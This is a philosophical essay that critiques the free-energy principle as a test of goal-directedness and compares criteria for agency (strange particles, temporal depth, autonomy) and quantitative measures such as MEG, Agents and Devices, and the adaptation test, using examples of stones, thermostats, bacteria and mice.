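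Byrnes accepts that Hamiltonian mechanics, a formulation of classical physics, is universal and useful. But he points out that it would be absurd to say that stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics, since it applies to everything and most things don't burn hydrogen. He objects in the same way when free-energy theorists write that an agent learns a model of its surroundings in order to minimise free energy. He imagines a very simple organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings. It would have nothing to learn and no machinery for learning, yet the free-energy principle would apply to it as much as to any other organism. Whether an organism learns is therefore a separate hypothesis that needs its own test.

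One could say that even this organism learns, because its internal states come to match its surroundings. But by that standard a stone also learns, since its temperature comes to match that of the air, and saying that something learns no longer tells us anything special about organisms. The same is true of goals. A principle that also covers stones doesn't imply that mice seek cheese, just as it doesn't imply that stars burn hydrogen. The comparison with Hamilton's principle shows how the free-energy principle could be useful, but it also supports Byrnes on this point.

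Whether the principle is useful is a separate dispute. Byrnes writes that every concrete claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms is easier to discuss without it. Leventov answers with an experiment by Kagan and colleagues (2022), who grew human or rodent neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simulation of the arcade game Pong. Drawing on active inference, they gave the cultures feedback on the results of their activity, and reported apparent learning within five minutes, which did not occur in control conditions. According to *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, this result is hard to make sense of without active inference. Because the cultures might have failed to learn, the experiment tested a hypothesis about how neurons respond to feedback. It did not test the free-energy principle, which would have applied to the cultures whatever the outcome.

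They also disagree about a lizard that moves to warm spots when it is cold and to cool spots when it is hot. Byrnes would describe it as learning from reward, where warmth is rewarding to a cold lizard and coolness to a hot one. He thinks it only confuses matters to say that the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction true. Leventov replies that neither description has special status, and that scientists should find out which algorithm better predicts the lizard's behavior. He prefers active inference because it is more general and includes reward-based learning as a limiting case.

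If active inference can reproduce whatever the reward-based account predicts, a lizard that behaves as both predict gives us no reason to prefer active inference, the more general theory. To compare the theories by their predictions, we need a case where a particular model of each kind predicts something different. Suppose two paths lead to equally warm rocks, and one passes a crevice the lizard has never explored. An active-inference model that assigns value to information predicts a preference for the path past the crevice, while a model that rewards only temperature predicts no preference. If researchers specify both models beforehand, they can learn something from which path the lizard takes.

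Leventov also sees an advantage in generality. Nobody knows how the first highly capable AI systems will work, so he wants concepts that can be used to discuss agents of any design. This is a good reason to look for a common vocabulary, but it gives us no reason to expect that such a vocabulary will let us identify a particular system's goals.

Ramstead and colleagues accept that the principle is vacuously true of all sorts of things, which they call "really a consequence of its generality". They think it can't support any conclusive statement about what separates living things from non-living ones, or conscious things from the rest, and they welcome this. In their view, anyone who insists on a principled distinction is committed to a vital force, as if perception and action obeyed different laws from those that govern a stone. But we can distinguish stars from stones without supposing they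 obey different laws, because stars are hot and dense enough at the centre to fuse hydrogen. Likewise, someone who thinks a mouse has goals and a stone doesn't can say that they differ in how they are organised. López-Díaz and Gershenson are among those who try to specify what kind of organisation matters.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who defends the principle, considers a slightly different worry. A theorist could find out what someone believes and then invent whatever priors would have led to it, which would make the theory a source of just-so stories. Hohwy replies that with enough ingenuity one can also describe almost any trait as enhancing fitness, but no serious person rejects the theory of evolution for that reason, because a great deal of detailed evidence also supports it. He admits that the free-energy principle has far less evidence.

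His remedy is to establish priors on independent grounds. Experiments show, for instance, that people expect light to come more or less from above. A psychologist can use this expectation to explain why people see a shaded disc as a bump and not a dent, without having invented it for that purpose. For goals, an experimenter could measure how many times a thirsty mouse will press a lever for water and how many times for food, write a preference prior from these numbers, and use it to predict which way the mouse will turn in a maze. If the mouse went the other way, that would be evidence against the prior. The prior would have content because she measured it in one setting and tested it in another, and she could do the same with a utility without using the free-energy principle.

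### True of everything, or informative about some things

These replies leave a defender with a choice about how broadly to apply the principle. If it covers everything that persists, it is true of the marble, the governor and the mouse by definition, and we can't use it to tell which of them has a goal. The defender can instead restrict it to systems with some further property. We could then use it to tell the three apart, but it would no longer be a principle about everything that persists, and it could be false.

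Hohwy faces this choice when he asks what evidence would refute the principle. He suggests a creature that stayed within a limited set of states without doing anything to stay there, but notices that an ordinary stone fits this description. He says one way out is to restrict the principle to creatures that keep moving through the whole range of states expected of them. The stone is then not a counterexample, because the principle no longer claims to cover it.

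An argument can go wrong by using both readings at once. Suppose a biologist argues that a cell must have goals because the free-energy principle is a mathematical truth. That truth is the broad reading, which holds equally for stones. To conclude that the cell has goals in a sense that would interest another biologist, she needs a narrow reading, and she has offered no evidence for one.

Some uses of the principle escape the objection. A physicist who uses it only to write equations of motion makes no claim about goals. Theorists can also avoid the objection by ascribing goals only to systems with some additional feature, provided that they say what the feature is, show that some persisting things lack it, and explain what it has to do with goals. A modeller who fixes a preference prior in advance, as with the mouse and its cheese, avoids it too, because the resulting claim could be wrong.

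The argument succeeds against the reading on which a system counts as having a goal simply because it persists, and its goal is whatever state it persists in. On that reading, an engine that had rusted solid would have the goal of zero speed and would always achieve it, so no test could show the claim to be wrong. By contrast, an engineer who says that a governor seeks 60 revolutions per minute can test her claim by adding a load to the engine and seeing which way the valve moves.

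## Distinctions the free-energy principle draws among the systems it covers

Proponents who want the free-energy principle to cover everything that persists can still deny that everything it covers is an agent. They sort systems into kinds and ascribe agency only to some of these kinds. Whether this answers the charge of triviality depends on what distinguishes the kinds and whether an observer could detect it. A stone, a thermostat and a bacterium make a useful test, since most people would expect a classification of agents to rank the stone lowest and the bacterium highest.

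### Inert and active particles

Friston and colleagues use "particle" for a thing of any size that has a Markov blanket and whose internal states can carry beliefs in their technical sense. A particle is active if it has active states, the boundary states that its interior can influence, and inert if it has none. An inert particle's surroundings can affect its interior, but its interior has no effect on them.

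Some proponents of the free-energy principle think the distinction between inert and active particles rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind to some degree. An observer can learn about internal states only through their effects on active states, so nobody could tell whether an inert particle, which has no active states, was minimising free energy. The interior of a black hole is an example. They conclude that claims about minds can concern only active particles.

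This argument shows at most that we could have no evidence of a mind in an inert particle, which a panpsychist who already believes in undetectable minds can accept. The distinction could still be useful if it separated stones from organisms, but it probably doesn't. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) point out in *Between pebbles and organisms* that a pebble releases heat and affects how neighbouring pebbles move, and these influences count as active states. They suggest treating its surface molecules as sensory states, the molecules just beneath as active states, and the rest as internal states.

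If heat passes only between neighbouring layers, this partition obeys the rules about influence. We can't classify the pebble as inert by counting everything beneath the surface as internal, because a warm interior heats the surface, and the rules don't allow internal states to influence sensory ones. So a pebble that gives back the heat it has absorbed seems to be active. We can detect that heat from outside by warming a pebble and holding a hand near it.

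Friston had earlier used information length, which roughly measures how much a system's internal states vary, to distinguish inert systems from active ones. A pebble's internal states vary little. Van Es and Kirchhoff reply that a whole shingle beach could be treated as the system. Its internal states vary more as pebbles are added, and with enough pebbles its information length might resemble a bacterium's.

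### Conservative particles

An active particle is conservative if random fluctuations in its own states are negligible, and dissipative if they aren't. Assuming that these fluctuations are negligible allowed Friston and colleagues to extend their account from beliefs to purposeful-looking actions.

This distinction also depends on noise, which an observer can estimate by repeating the same disturbance and seeing how much the response varies. Because fluctuations average out in large systems, Friston and colleagues say one could argue that all macroscopic particles are conservative, which would include the stone and the thermostat.

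A bacterium is harder to classify because *E. coli* alternates straight runs with tumbles that turn it in a more or less random direction. Friston and colleagues mention chemotaxis, movement guided by the concentration of a chemical, as an example of how a conservative particle with a short time horizon behaves. That description fits the average drift of many bacteria but not the path of any single one. Under a strict reading of the definition, the stone appears purposeful but an individual bacterium does not.

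### Strange particles

A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active states can influence its internal states only through its sensory states. It must also meet a version of the one-to-one condition, in which different sensory paths have different most likely internal paths. We can then label each internal path with a probability distribution over everything that might have caused the sensations, including the particle's own actions. Friston and colleagues interpret this label as a belief about what the particle is doing and associate it with agency and a sense of selfhood.

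One example is a fish that appears, to someone watching, to search for food. One suggested reading is that the fish itself believes it is moving through the water in a fortunate way that keeps bringing food to its mouth, and its movements make that belief come true. The fish doesn't have to recognise that it is the one acting. In this account, only further kinds of particle recognise that they are acting, and these also have beliefs about how uncertain their beliefs are.

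In another simulation, an agent has to work out whether a face is upright, inverted or rotated by looking at one small part at a time. Its preferences are suppressed, so it looks wherever it expects to learn most, and it tends not to return to a place it has just examined. This looks much more like agency than anything a thermostat does, but the definition of a strange particle doesn't require such behaviour.

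Friston and colleagues say that a thermostat can show only a weak sort of sentience, without saying which kind of particle it is. Applying their definition to it is my own reasoning. Imagine an electronic thermostat with a temperature sensor, a circuit that smooths the sensor's reading, and a controller that sets the heater's power. The controller supplies 100 watts for every degree by which the smoothed reading falls short of 20. The sensor's reading is the sensory state, the smoothed reading is the internal state, the controller's setting is the active state, and the room is external. In degrees per minute,

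(rate of change of smoothed reading) = (sensor reading) − (smoothed reading).

The controller's setting doesn't appear in this equation, so it can affect the smoothed reading only by warming the room, which then warms the sensor. The definition would even let the heater warm the sensor directly. We can assume noise in a well-made circuit is negligible. The one-to-one condition also holds, because we can work backwards from the smoothed reading. If it is 15 degrees and rising by 0.5 degrees a minute, the sensor must read 15.5. The thermostat therefore meets the formal definition of a strange particle, and we can label its internal state with a belief about the room and a belief that the controller is set to 500 watts.

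A thermostat whose only internal state is an on/off switch fails the one-to-one condition, because steady readings of 12 and 13 degrees both leave the switch on. It is hard to believe that replacing the switch with a smoothing circuit turns the thermostat into an agent.

The thermostat's "belief" about its own action is also less sophisticated than the word suggests, because no part of the circuit has to compute what the controller is doing. A conservative particle's sensory path determines its actions, so the label of 500 watts is certain to be right.

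If an engineer adds a wire that lets the controller's setting directly affect the smoothed reading, the circuit receives more information about the thermostat's action. But the thermostat is no longer strange, because an active state now influences an internal one. An observer can make it strange again by counting the signal in the wire as another sensory state, since active states are allowed to influence sensory ones. The same device can therefore be classified differently depending on how the observer draws its boundary.

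A stone isn't strange, because heat flows both ways between touching layers. Any layer the core can warm can also warm the core. Internal states can't influence sensory ones, so such a layer must be active, and it influences the interior directly.

A bacterium probably isn't strange either. In *E. coli* and many other species, ions flowing into the cell drive the flagella, the filaments it swims with. Swimming therefore changes the cell's interior without going through its senses. A modeller could neglect this effect as too small to matter, but the classification would then depend on what the modeller is willing to neglect. Without such allowances, the definition counts a good thermostat as an agent but not a bacterium.

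The condition seems to pick out one-way signalling from sensor to interior to output, which engineers build into many control devices. That is a real difference between a thermostat and a stone, but we usually need to look inside to find it. According to *As One and Many*, the separation a Markov blanket provides is statistical and not necessarily causal, whereas the definition of a strange particle concerns direct influence. Friston and colleagues suggest testing for patterns of influence by fitting rival models to recordings of a particle and its surroundings. This is sensible, but they also say internal states are unmeasurable by construction.

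Once we stipulate the pattern of influence, the mathematical result about strange particles follows by the same kind of reasoning as the free-energy lemma. Calling that pattern agency is an interpretation that the result doesn't establish, and the thermostat example suggests that it ascribes agency too readily.

### Looking ahead

Another proposal is that agents look ahead. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, begin with two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. Each clock's swing moves the beam slightly, which affects the other clock, until the two synchronise. The beam serves as a Markov blanket between them. Because their movements are closely related, we can describe each pendulum as inferring the state of the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this *mere active inference* and deny that it makes the pendulums autonomous.

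In *adaptive active inference*, a system compares possible actions by the free energy it expects from each. This requires a generative model with temporal depth, meaning one that covers the future consequences of the system's actions. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that could jump between beams. A pendulum that compared actions in this way would search for a beam whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum.

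They argue that every living thing must have such a model. An organism has to correct disturbances and avoid fatal situations, so it must be able to infer the consequences of its actions. A creature that can't swim, for example, must keep away from the riverbank.

I don't think this follows. A thermostat corrects disturbances without comparing possible futures. Kirchhoff and colleagues themselves suggest that after some creatures have drowned, natural selection may give later generations a prior belief that creatures like them are not found in water. But selection could just as well give them a reflex to turn back from wet ground, which requires no model of drowning. *E. coli* can find food with a short memory and no forecast, by comparing the present concentration of a chemical with that of a few seconds ago and tumbling less when it has risen.

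In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) are more cautious about bacteria, saying that a single cell may lack advanced agency. Friston co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival schools.

Beni and Friston use temporal depth to distinguish kinds of goal-directedness. They start from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who listed five things that people describe as directed towards an end:

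- processes that follow from physical laws, such as a cup of tea cooling
- processes that a program controls
- features that natural selection has adapted
- deliberate behaviour, as when some lionesses attack their prey while others cut off its escape
- a supposed tendency of the whole of nature towards perfection.

For Beni and Friston, the cooling tea is directed towards room temperature only in an austere sense, because it has no model of what its actions will lead to. A person who adds milk to her tea has such a model. She expects to scald her tongue if she drinks it now, and she may take a small sip to find out how hot it is. On this view, a goal is an intended future state that the system can fail to reach. Inferring goals from a system's typical states did not allow for such failure.

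A simple thermostat might belong among Mayr's program-controlled processes, since he allows for artificial programs. But it responds only to the present temperature, so it has no temporal depth. A more sophisticated heating controller could have some. Suppose two controllers both start the boiler at 5 a.m., and both houses reach 20 degrees by 7. One controller uses a timer set to 5, while the other simulates the house with different starting times and chooses the latest one that reaches 20 degrees by 7.

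We can't tell which is which from their behaviour this morning. But if we install a boiler twice as powerful and enter its rating into both controllers, the planner should start later, while the timer will still start at five. An observer can therefore get evidence of temporal depth from outside by changing an action's consequences, provided she knows what information the system has. The evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because a designer could have given the timer a list of starting times for different boilers.

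Beni and Friston's treatment of evolution suggests that we need this sort of evidence about how a system works. They acknowledge that one can describe natural selection as if it anticipated which traits would help a species survive, but they reject that description because selection acts only among the organisms that exist now. This is a good reason, and it concerns the mechanism of evolution. If a modeller's description were enough, she could also attribute a deep model to the tea, with which it "plans" to reach room temperature within an hour, and she would predict exactly the same cooling as she would without it.

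They also contrast agents with Markovian processes, in which the next step depends only on the present state. Kirchhoff and colleagues similarly describe pendulums as enslaved to the here and now. However, whether a process is Markovian depends on which variables we include. The planning controller's next action depends on the present temperature and the plan in its memory, so the controller is Markovian too if we count its memory as part of its present state. The free-energy principle also starts with an equation in which the flow depends only on the current state, so this contrast can't separate agents from everything else.

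Temporal depth produces some odd results as a scale of goal-directedness. A heating controller that plans a day ahead has a longer planning horizon than a mouse choosing between two doors, but few people would call the controller more goal-directed. Beni and Friston call depth a measure but give no procedure for calculating it from observations of a system.

The proposal based on temporal depth has an advantage over the claim that everything minimises free energy, because it distinguishes between systems: some can lack temporal depth. The free-energy principle also covers systems without it, such as pendulums, so the claim that a mouse looks ahead needs support beyond the principle itself.

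### Autonomy and the pebble

van Es and Kirchhoff look for what separates organisms from pebbles in how their processes depend on one another. They take over the enactive idea of autonomy, which combines precariousness with operational closure. A system is operationally closed if its processes form a network in which each helps to keep at least one other going and depends on at least one other in turn.

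Their simplified cell has three such processes. Metabolism produces the materials for a membrane. The membrane makes it possible to regulate what enters and leaves the cell. That regulation brings in the nutrients that sustain the metabolism and the membrane.

The processes involving a pebble in a river include the flow of the water, the presence of hard objects, the pebble's movement downstream, and the wearing away of its surface. The water moves the pebble against hard objects, which wear it down. But this wear doesn't keep the water flowing or the pebble moving. None of these processes depends on what it helps to produce, so the network they form isn't closed.

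They compared processes inside the cell with processes mostly outside the pebble, and one might object to that. They notice the difference, and answer that the pebble has no inside in the relevant sense because it isn't operationally closed. I think a defender can give a better answer by looking inside the pebble. We could say that each part of a crystal supports the others by helping to hold its neighbours in place, but the parts wouldn't disintegrate if we separated them. So the pebble is excluded mainly because it lacks precariousness.

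Requiring precariousness also excludes the thermostat, because its parts would survive disconnection, as would most of the hardware that runs a language-model agent. The bacterium counts as autonomous because it has to keep rebuilding itself.

According to van Es and Kirchhoff, we can test for operational closure empirically by mapping which of a system's processes depend on which others. This usually means interfering with the system, for example by blocking an enzyme and seeing whether the membrane deteriorates. Watching a bacterium swim towards food wouldn't show whether it is operationally closed. The result also depends on which processes we include. Nave's example of the water cycle suggests that closure may exist in things that aren't alive.

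The concept of autonomy comes from the enactive tradition, not the free-energy principle, but van Es and Kirchhoff want to express it in the principle's terms. They propose treating an autonomous system as a network of systems that sustain one another, each with its own Markov blanket. The blankets can represent the parts of such a network, but having a blanket doesn't imply that a part sustains anything else.

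Kirchhoff and colleagues had earlier equated operational closure with having a Markov blanket, and wrote that any system with a blanket embodies processes of self-generation. Since they also say that the pendulums have a blanket, this would imply that two clocks on a beam generate themselves. The later comparison with the pebble is more convincing because it separates closure from merely having a boundary.

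Some writers extend the idea of autonomy from metabolism to behaviour. *The Problem of Meaning* describes sensorimotor autonomy as a set of habits that sustain themselves, and situations matter to an agent because they help or hinder its habits. An artificial system with no metabolism might have this kind of autonomy. The paper raises the question of whether minimising free energy is sufficient for it, and notes that others have argued that pendulums, Watt governors and pebbles minimise free energy.

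### Where the criteria disagree

The proposals rank the three test cases differently. Several of these verdicts depend on my own application of the definitions.

| Criterion | Stone | Thermostat | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conservative | Yes | Yes | Only on average |
| Strange | No | Yes, with a smoothing circuit | Probably not |
| Temporally deep | No | Only if it plans | Disputed |
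| Autonomous | No | No | Yes |

A theorist can call the bacterium an agent and exclude the thermostat by choosing autonomy as the criterion, or get the opposite result by choosing strangeness. If they choose the criterion after deciding which system to include, it gives no independent reason for including that system.

A theorist who commits to a criterion beforehand still cannot use it to determine what a system's goal is. A thermostat set to 20 degrees and one set to 25 can have the same circuit and the same pattern of influences, so they meet exactly the same criteria in the table.

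## Measuring how much a goal hypothesis predicts

Thermostats set to 20 and 25 degrees switch off at different temperatures, so an observer can tell their goals apart by checking which setting better predicts when each switches off. This comparison means little unless she limits the goals she considers, because any behaviour fits some goal. She also needs an alternative explanation that involves no goal and might predict better. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure MacDermott and colleagues propose, uses the simplest alternative, a system that acts at random.

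### How MEG scores a hypothesis

The observer names the system's decisions, what it knows when it makes them, and the outcome that its supposed utility depends on. She then works out what a system with that utility would do. A system can pursue a goal imperfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that it could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, which is the most random behaviour that achieves exactly that level. This avoids assuming any pattern in the behaviour that the utility doesn't explain.

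For one decision with n options, the score is

MEG = the highest value, over all these model policies q, of the average of [log q(a) − log(1/n)],

where the average runs over the actions a that the system actually takes. For several decisions, the terms add up.

For a single decision, the model policies all follow the bounded-rational choice rule with a uniform default, and policies with different levels of success differ only in β. Finding the best predictor therefore means fitting β. In longer tasks, the same rule applies to a long-run value that includes later decisions. A computer can find the best β by raising it when the real system achieves more utility than the model and lowering it when the system achieves less.

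If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 again has a β of ln 2, or 0.69. The model then matches the mouse's choice probabilities exactly, so the score is the 0.19 nats by which they diverge from a coin toss. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69 nats, the maximum for two options. If an observer had specified both the utility and β = ln 2 in advance, 20 choices by the 80 per cent mouse would on average favour her hypothesis over a coin toss by 3.9 nats, or about 47 to 1.

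Multiplying the utility by a constant or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged, because β adjusts. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log-probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behaviour was the same. The multiplying constant can also be negative, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 for cheese, the same as a mouse that reaches it 80 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. They note that the score could instead be made negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

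The score lies between zero and the natural logarithm of the number of options, summed over the decisions. A random policy scores zero, and a policy that is uniquely best or uniquely worst scores the maximum. One perfect choice among eight doors scores 2.08, but one between two doors scores only 0.69, so it is hard to compare systems that face different problems.

A system also scores zero for any utility that its actions can't affect. The thermostat with the loose heater wire scores zero whether the hypothesized goal is 20 degrees or 12, because the only model policy left is to choose each action with equal probability.

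### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row. At each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of pushing it one square further up than its move would take it. The agent receives a reward of +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They calculated MEG for this reward and for the best utility function they could find by using a small neural network to assign utilities to squares.

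One experiment tested policies that take the best action except for a fixed share of the time, when they take a different action at random. The score for the true reward fell from 2.4 at a share of 0.1 to 0.20 at 0.5 and 0.008 at 0.9. At the same three shares, the scores for the network's utility were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09.

Surprisingly, the reward for which these policies are nearly optimal explains much less of their behaviour than a utility found by search. This is probably because the choice rule assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas these policies are as likely to step off the cliff as to waste a move. The network could be trained to find a utility under which stepping off the cliff was a less serious mistake. A low score may therefore mean that the observer is wrong about how the system makes mistakes, even if she is right about its goal.

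The other experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal to two, three or four squares.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When many policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at the goal, so the score for the true reward drops, though it rises slightly from three goal squares to four. The score for the utility found by the search stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks strongly directed at a narrower goal that fewer policies would achieve. With one goal square, the search found a utility that scored below the true reward. A perfect search with a flexible enough network would find one that scored at least as high, but this method guarantees only a lower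 bound.

### A stated utility and a free one

MEG can also score the mouse that chose the empty, one-crumb and two-crumb doors with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The stated utility of 0, 1 and 2 scores 0.124 nats per choice, which is 84 per cent of the 0.148 nats that the best possible utility scores. The gap of 0.024 nats per choice adds up to 24 nats over 1,000 choices, which was enough to refute the stated utility, but a hypothesis can be slightly wrong and still predict much better than chance.

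A utility of 0, 0 and 1, under which the mouse cares only about the two-crumb door, also scores 0.148. An observer can trust this score if she proposed the utility in advance, but not if she found it by searching for the best fit, because the search also fits chance patterns in the choices. Even if a mouse chose among three doors entirely at random, the best-fitting utility for its first 20 choices would beat chance by about 0.05 nats per choice on average. The observer can correct for this by fitting the utility to some of the choices and scoring it on the rest.

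The observer also has to restrict which outcomes a utility may depend on. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if utilities can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. They therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little. They avoid the problem by choosing outcomes that exclude the actions, and mention penalising complicated utilities as an alternative.

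Suppose a mouse always goes left, and the cheese is on the left half the time. The mouse scores zero for the goal of getting cheese and 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. The second goal may just redescribe a habit, and allowing only utilities about cheese excludes it. But if the left side is warmer and the mouse wants warmth, an observer who didn't measure temperature would miss a real goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and don't conclude from a low score that a system has no goal.

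### Letting a device explanation win

A goal hypothesis predicts a working thermostat's behaviour much better than the assumption that it acts at random, but so does the rule "if the room is below 20 degrees, switch on", so beating random action is a weak test. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with rules of this kind. It calls a system a device if we describe it by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it tries to achieve. The observer starts with even odds between the two descriptions and updates them by Bayes' rule as she watches the system.

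Each side of the comparison is a weighted mixture of many hypotheses. A side that could explain almost anything has to spread its probability thinly, so it gains less when one of its hypotheses fits. Describing a falling stone as an agent that wants to reach the ground does badly, because this goal doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case, since its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is much shorter to describe as wanting to win at go than as a device, which would take a huge list of numbers.

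They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move, which allows more than 10^14 rules. An agent could have one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon, and could make mistakes. The table gives the surprisal of each path in nats, and a lower number means a better explanation.

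| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still favours the agent explanation because the balloon was so hard to reach. Wall-following decisively favours the device explanation, although an observer might say that the triangle wants to avoid the walls.

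On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to a different one. The hypothesis of an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than the device hypothesis, at 92.1 nats against 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, with a small penalty in probability, the figure fell to 30.3, so whether the triangle was better described as an agent or a device depended on which goals the observer allowed.

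It can also depend on how she weights explanations. In a general version of the method, every computable rule is a possible device, and each extra bit in its description halves its weight. But a device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so the advantage of an agent explanation over the device explanations is limited by the number of bits needed to describe the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. Agents would not be penalised for the time their planning takes, so everything might look like an agent, and they propose a separate penalty on agents to compensate. McGregor and colleagues see a further challenge in their own theorem that any deterministic behaviour is uniquely optimal in some imagined environment. The triangle experiment avoids this problem because it fixes the environment and allows only four goals.

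### Changing what the actions do

A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe. Its position is then optimal for reducing the flow of water, but that position wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents*, where they define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They object that a method like that of Orseau and colleagues could mistake the rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does.

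The main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, but slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent. Going left becomes the better choice if an experimenter either moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips. A mouse that learns about either change and switches sides passes the test.

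The test can also separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. MEG can't make this distinction from the original behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the earlier outcome scores at least as high as the later one.

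An ordinary thermostat fails the adaptation test because it would keep sending the same signals if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They make a similar point about reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to a changed environment but the resulting policy generally doesn't once training has stopped. This seems useful for explaining where a simple device's apparent goal comes from, though it no longer places the goal in the device itself.

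For this test, the experimenter has to make sure the system can find out about the change. A mouse that keeps going right may not want cheese, or may not have noticed that the cheese has moved. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and utilities, but they assume that every agent responds optimally to every change.

MacDermott and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, add that the procedure requires someone to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms", but doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse can count as an agent with these labels and not without them. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. But MEG, unlike the adaptation test, has the weakness of measuring prediction only in the situations the system happens to meet. Two almost identical policies can get very different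 scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places. Calculating MEG under deliberately changed conditions might combine the strengths of both methods, but MacDermott and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Internal states that update like beliefs

An observer who can see inside a system has another way to restrict what she ascribes to it. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) assigns a belief to each internal state and requires the beliefs to update by Bayes' rule whenever an input arrives. The beliefs only have to be consistent with one another and with some model of where the inputs come from, so they need not be true.

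One of their examples is a machine that receives a series of signals, each either heads or tails, and stores only how many more heads than tails it has received. We can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the signals. If the first coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, each extra head multiplies the odds on the first coin by 1.5, and a lead of three heads represents a 77 per cent belief that it is the first coin. If the coins instead land heads 80 and 20 per cent of the time, each extra head multiplies the odds by 4, and the same lead represents a 98 per cent belief. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the machine's workings favours either.

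Many machines have no interesting interpretation. Suppose a given input could take a machine from its present state to any of its states. Bayes' rule prescribes one new belief for that input, so every state would have to stand for the same belief, and the machine could never learn anything. The requirement therefore rules out many machines, but taken strictly it may rule out too many, because noise in a real circuit might occasionally carry any state into any other. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate inference, which would presumably tolerate some noise.

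*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) brings in goals by also requiring the system's actions to be optimal given its beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting for reward when part of the situation is hidden.) Suppose the coin machine, with a lead of three heads, accepts a bet that wins 1 if the first coin is in use and loses 10 if it isn't. Accepting makes sense only if the machine is more than about 91 per cent sure that the first coin is in use. So if we assume the machine wants to win, we can no longer interpret it as 77 per cent sure. Its actions narrow down the beliefs we can ascribe to it, but only if we assume a goal.

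### A comparable test for active inference

McGregor and colleagues point out that work on the free-energy principle tends to look for a single privileged set of beliefs, tied to the environment a system typically inhabits. Virgo and colleagues think that separating a system's model from its true surroundings might make the principle's assumptions clearer, though they don't know exactly how the two approaches are related. An active-inference modeller who fixes her model before the runs already makes this separation, and can then compare the model's predictions with those of one that makes no inferences.

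The mouse has a preference prior of 0.9 for cheese, and the smell is right nine times in ten. Following the smell therefore has an expected surprisal of 0.33 nats, and going the other way has one of 2.08 nats. If each action's probability falls exponentially with its expected surprisal, the model predicts that the mouse will follow the smell 85 per cent of the time. If the mouse actually follows it 80 per cent of the time, the model predicts its choices better than a coin toss does, by an average of 0.18 nats per choice.

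That result is less impressive beside the 0.19 scored by a device that simply turns towards the stronger smell 80 per cent of the time. The device has an unfair advantage because it was fitted to the data, but more runs of the same kind would still do little to show that the mouse makes inferences.

The modeller could instead make the smell less reliable, right only six times in ten, and give the mouse time to learn this. Her model now predicts that the mouse will follow the smell 61 per cent of the time, while the device still predicts 80 per cent. If the mouse's choices match her model, each choice favours it over the device by about 0.1 nats on average, and 100 choices favour it by more than 10,000 to 1. This is the adaptation test with numerical predictions, and such a result would be evidence that the mouse chooses actions by their likely outcomes.

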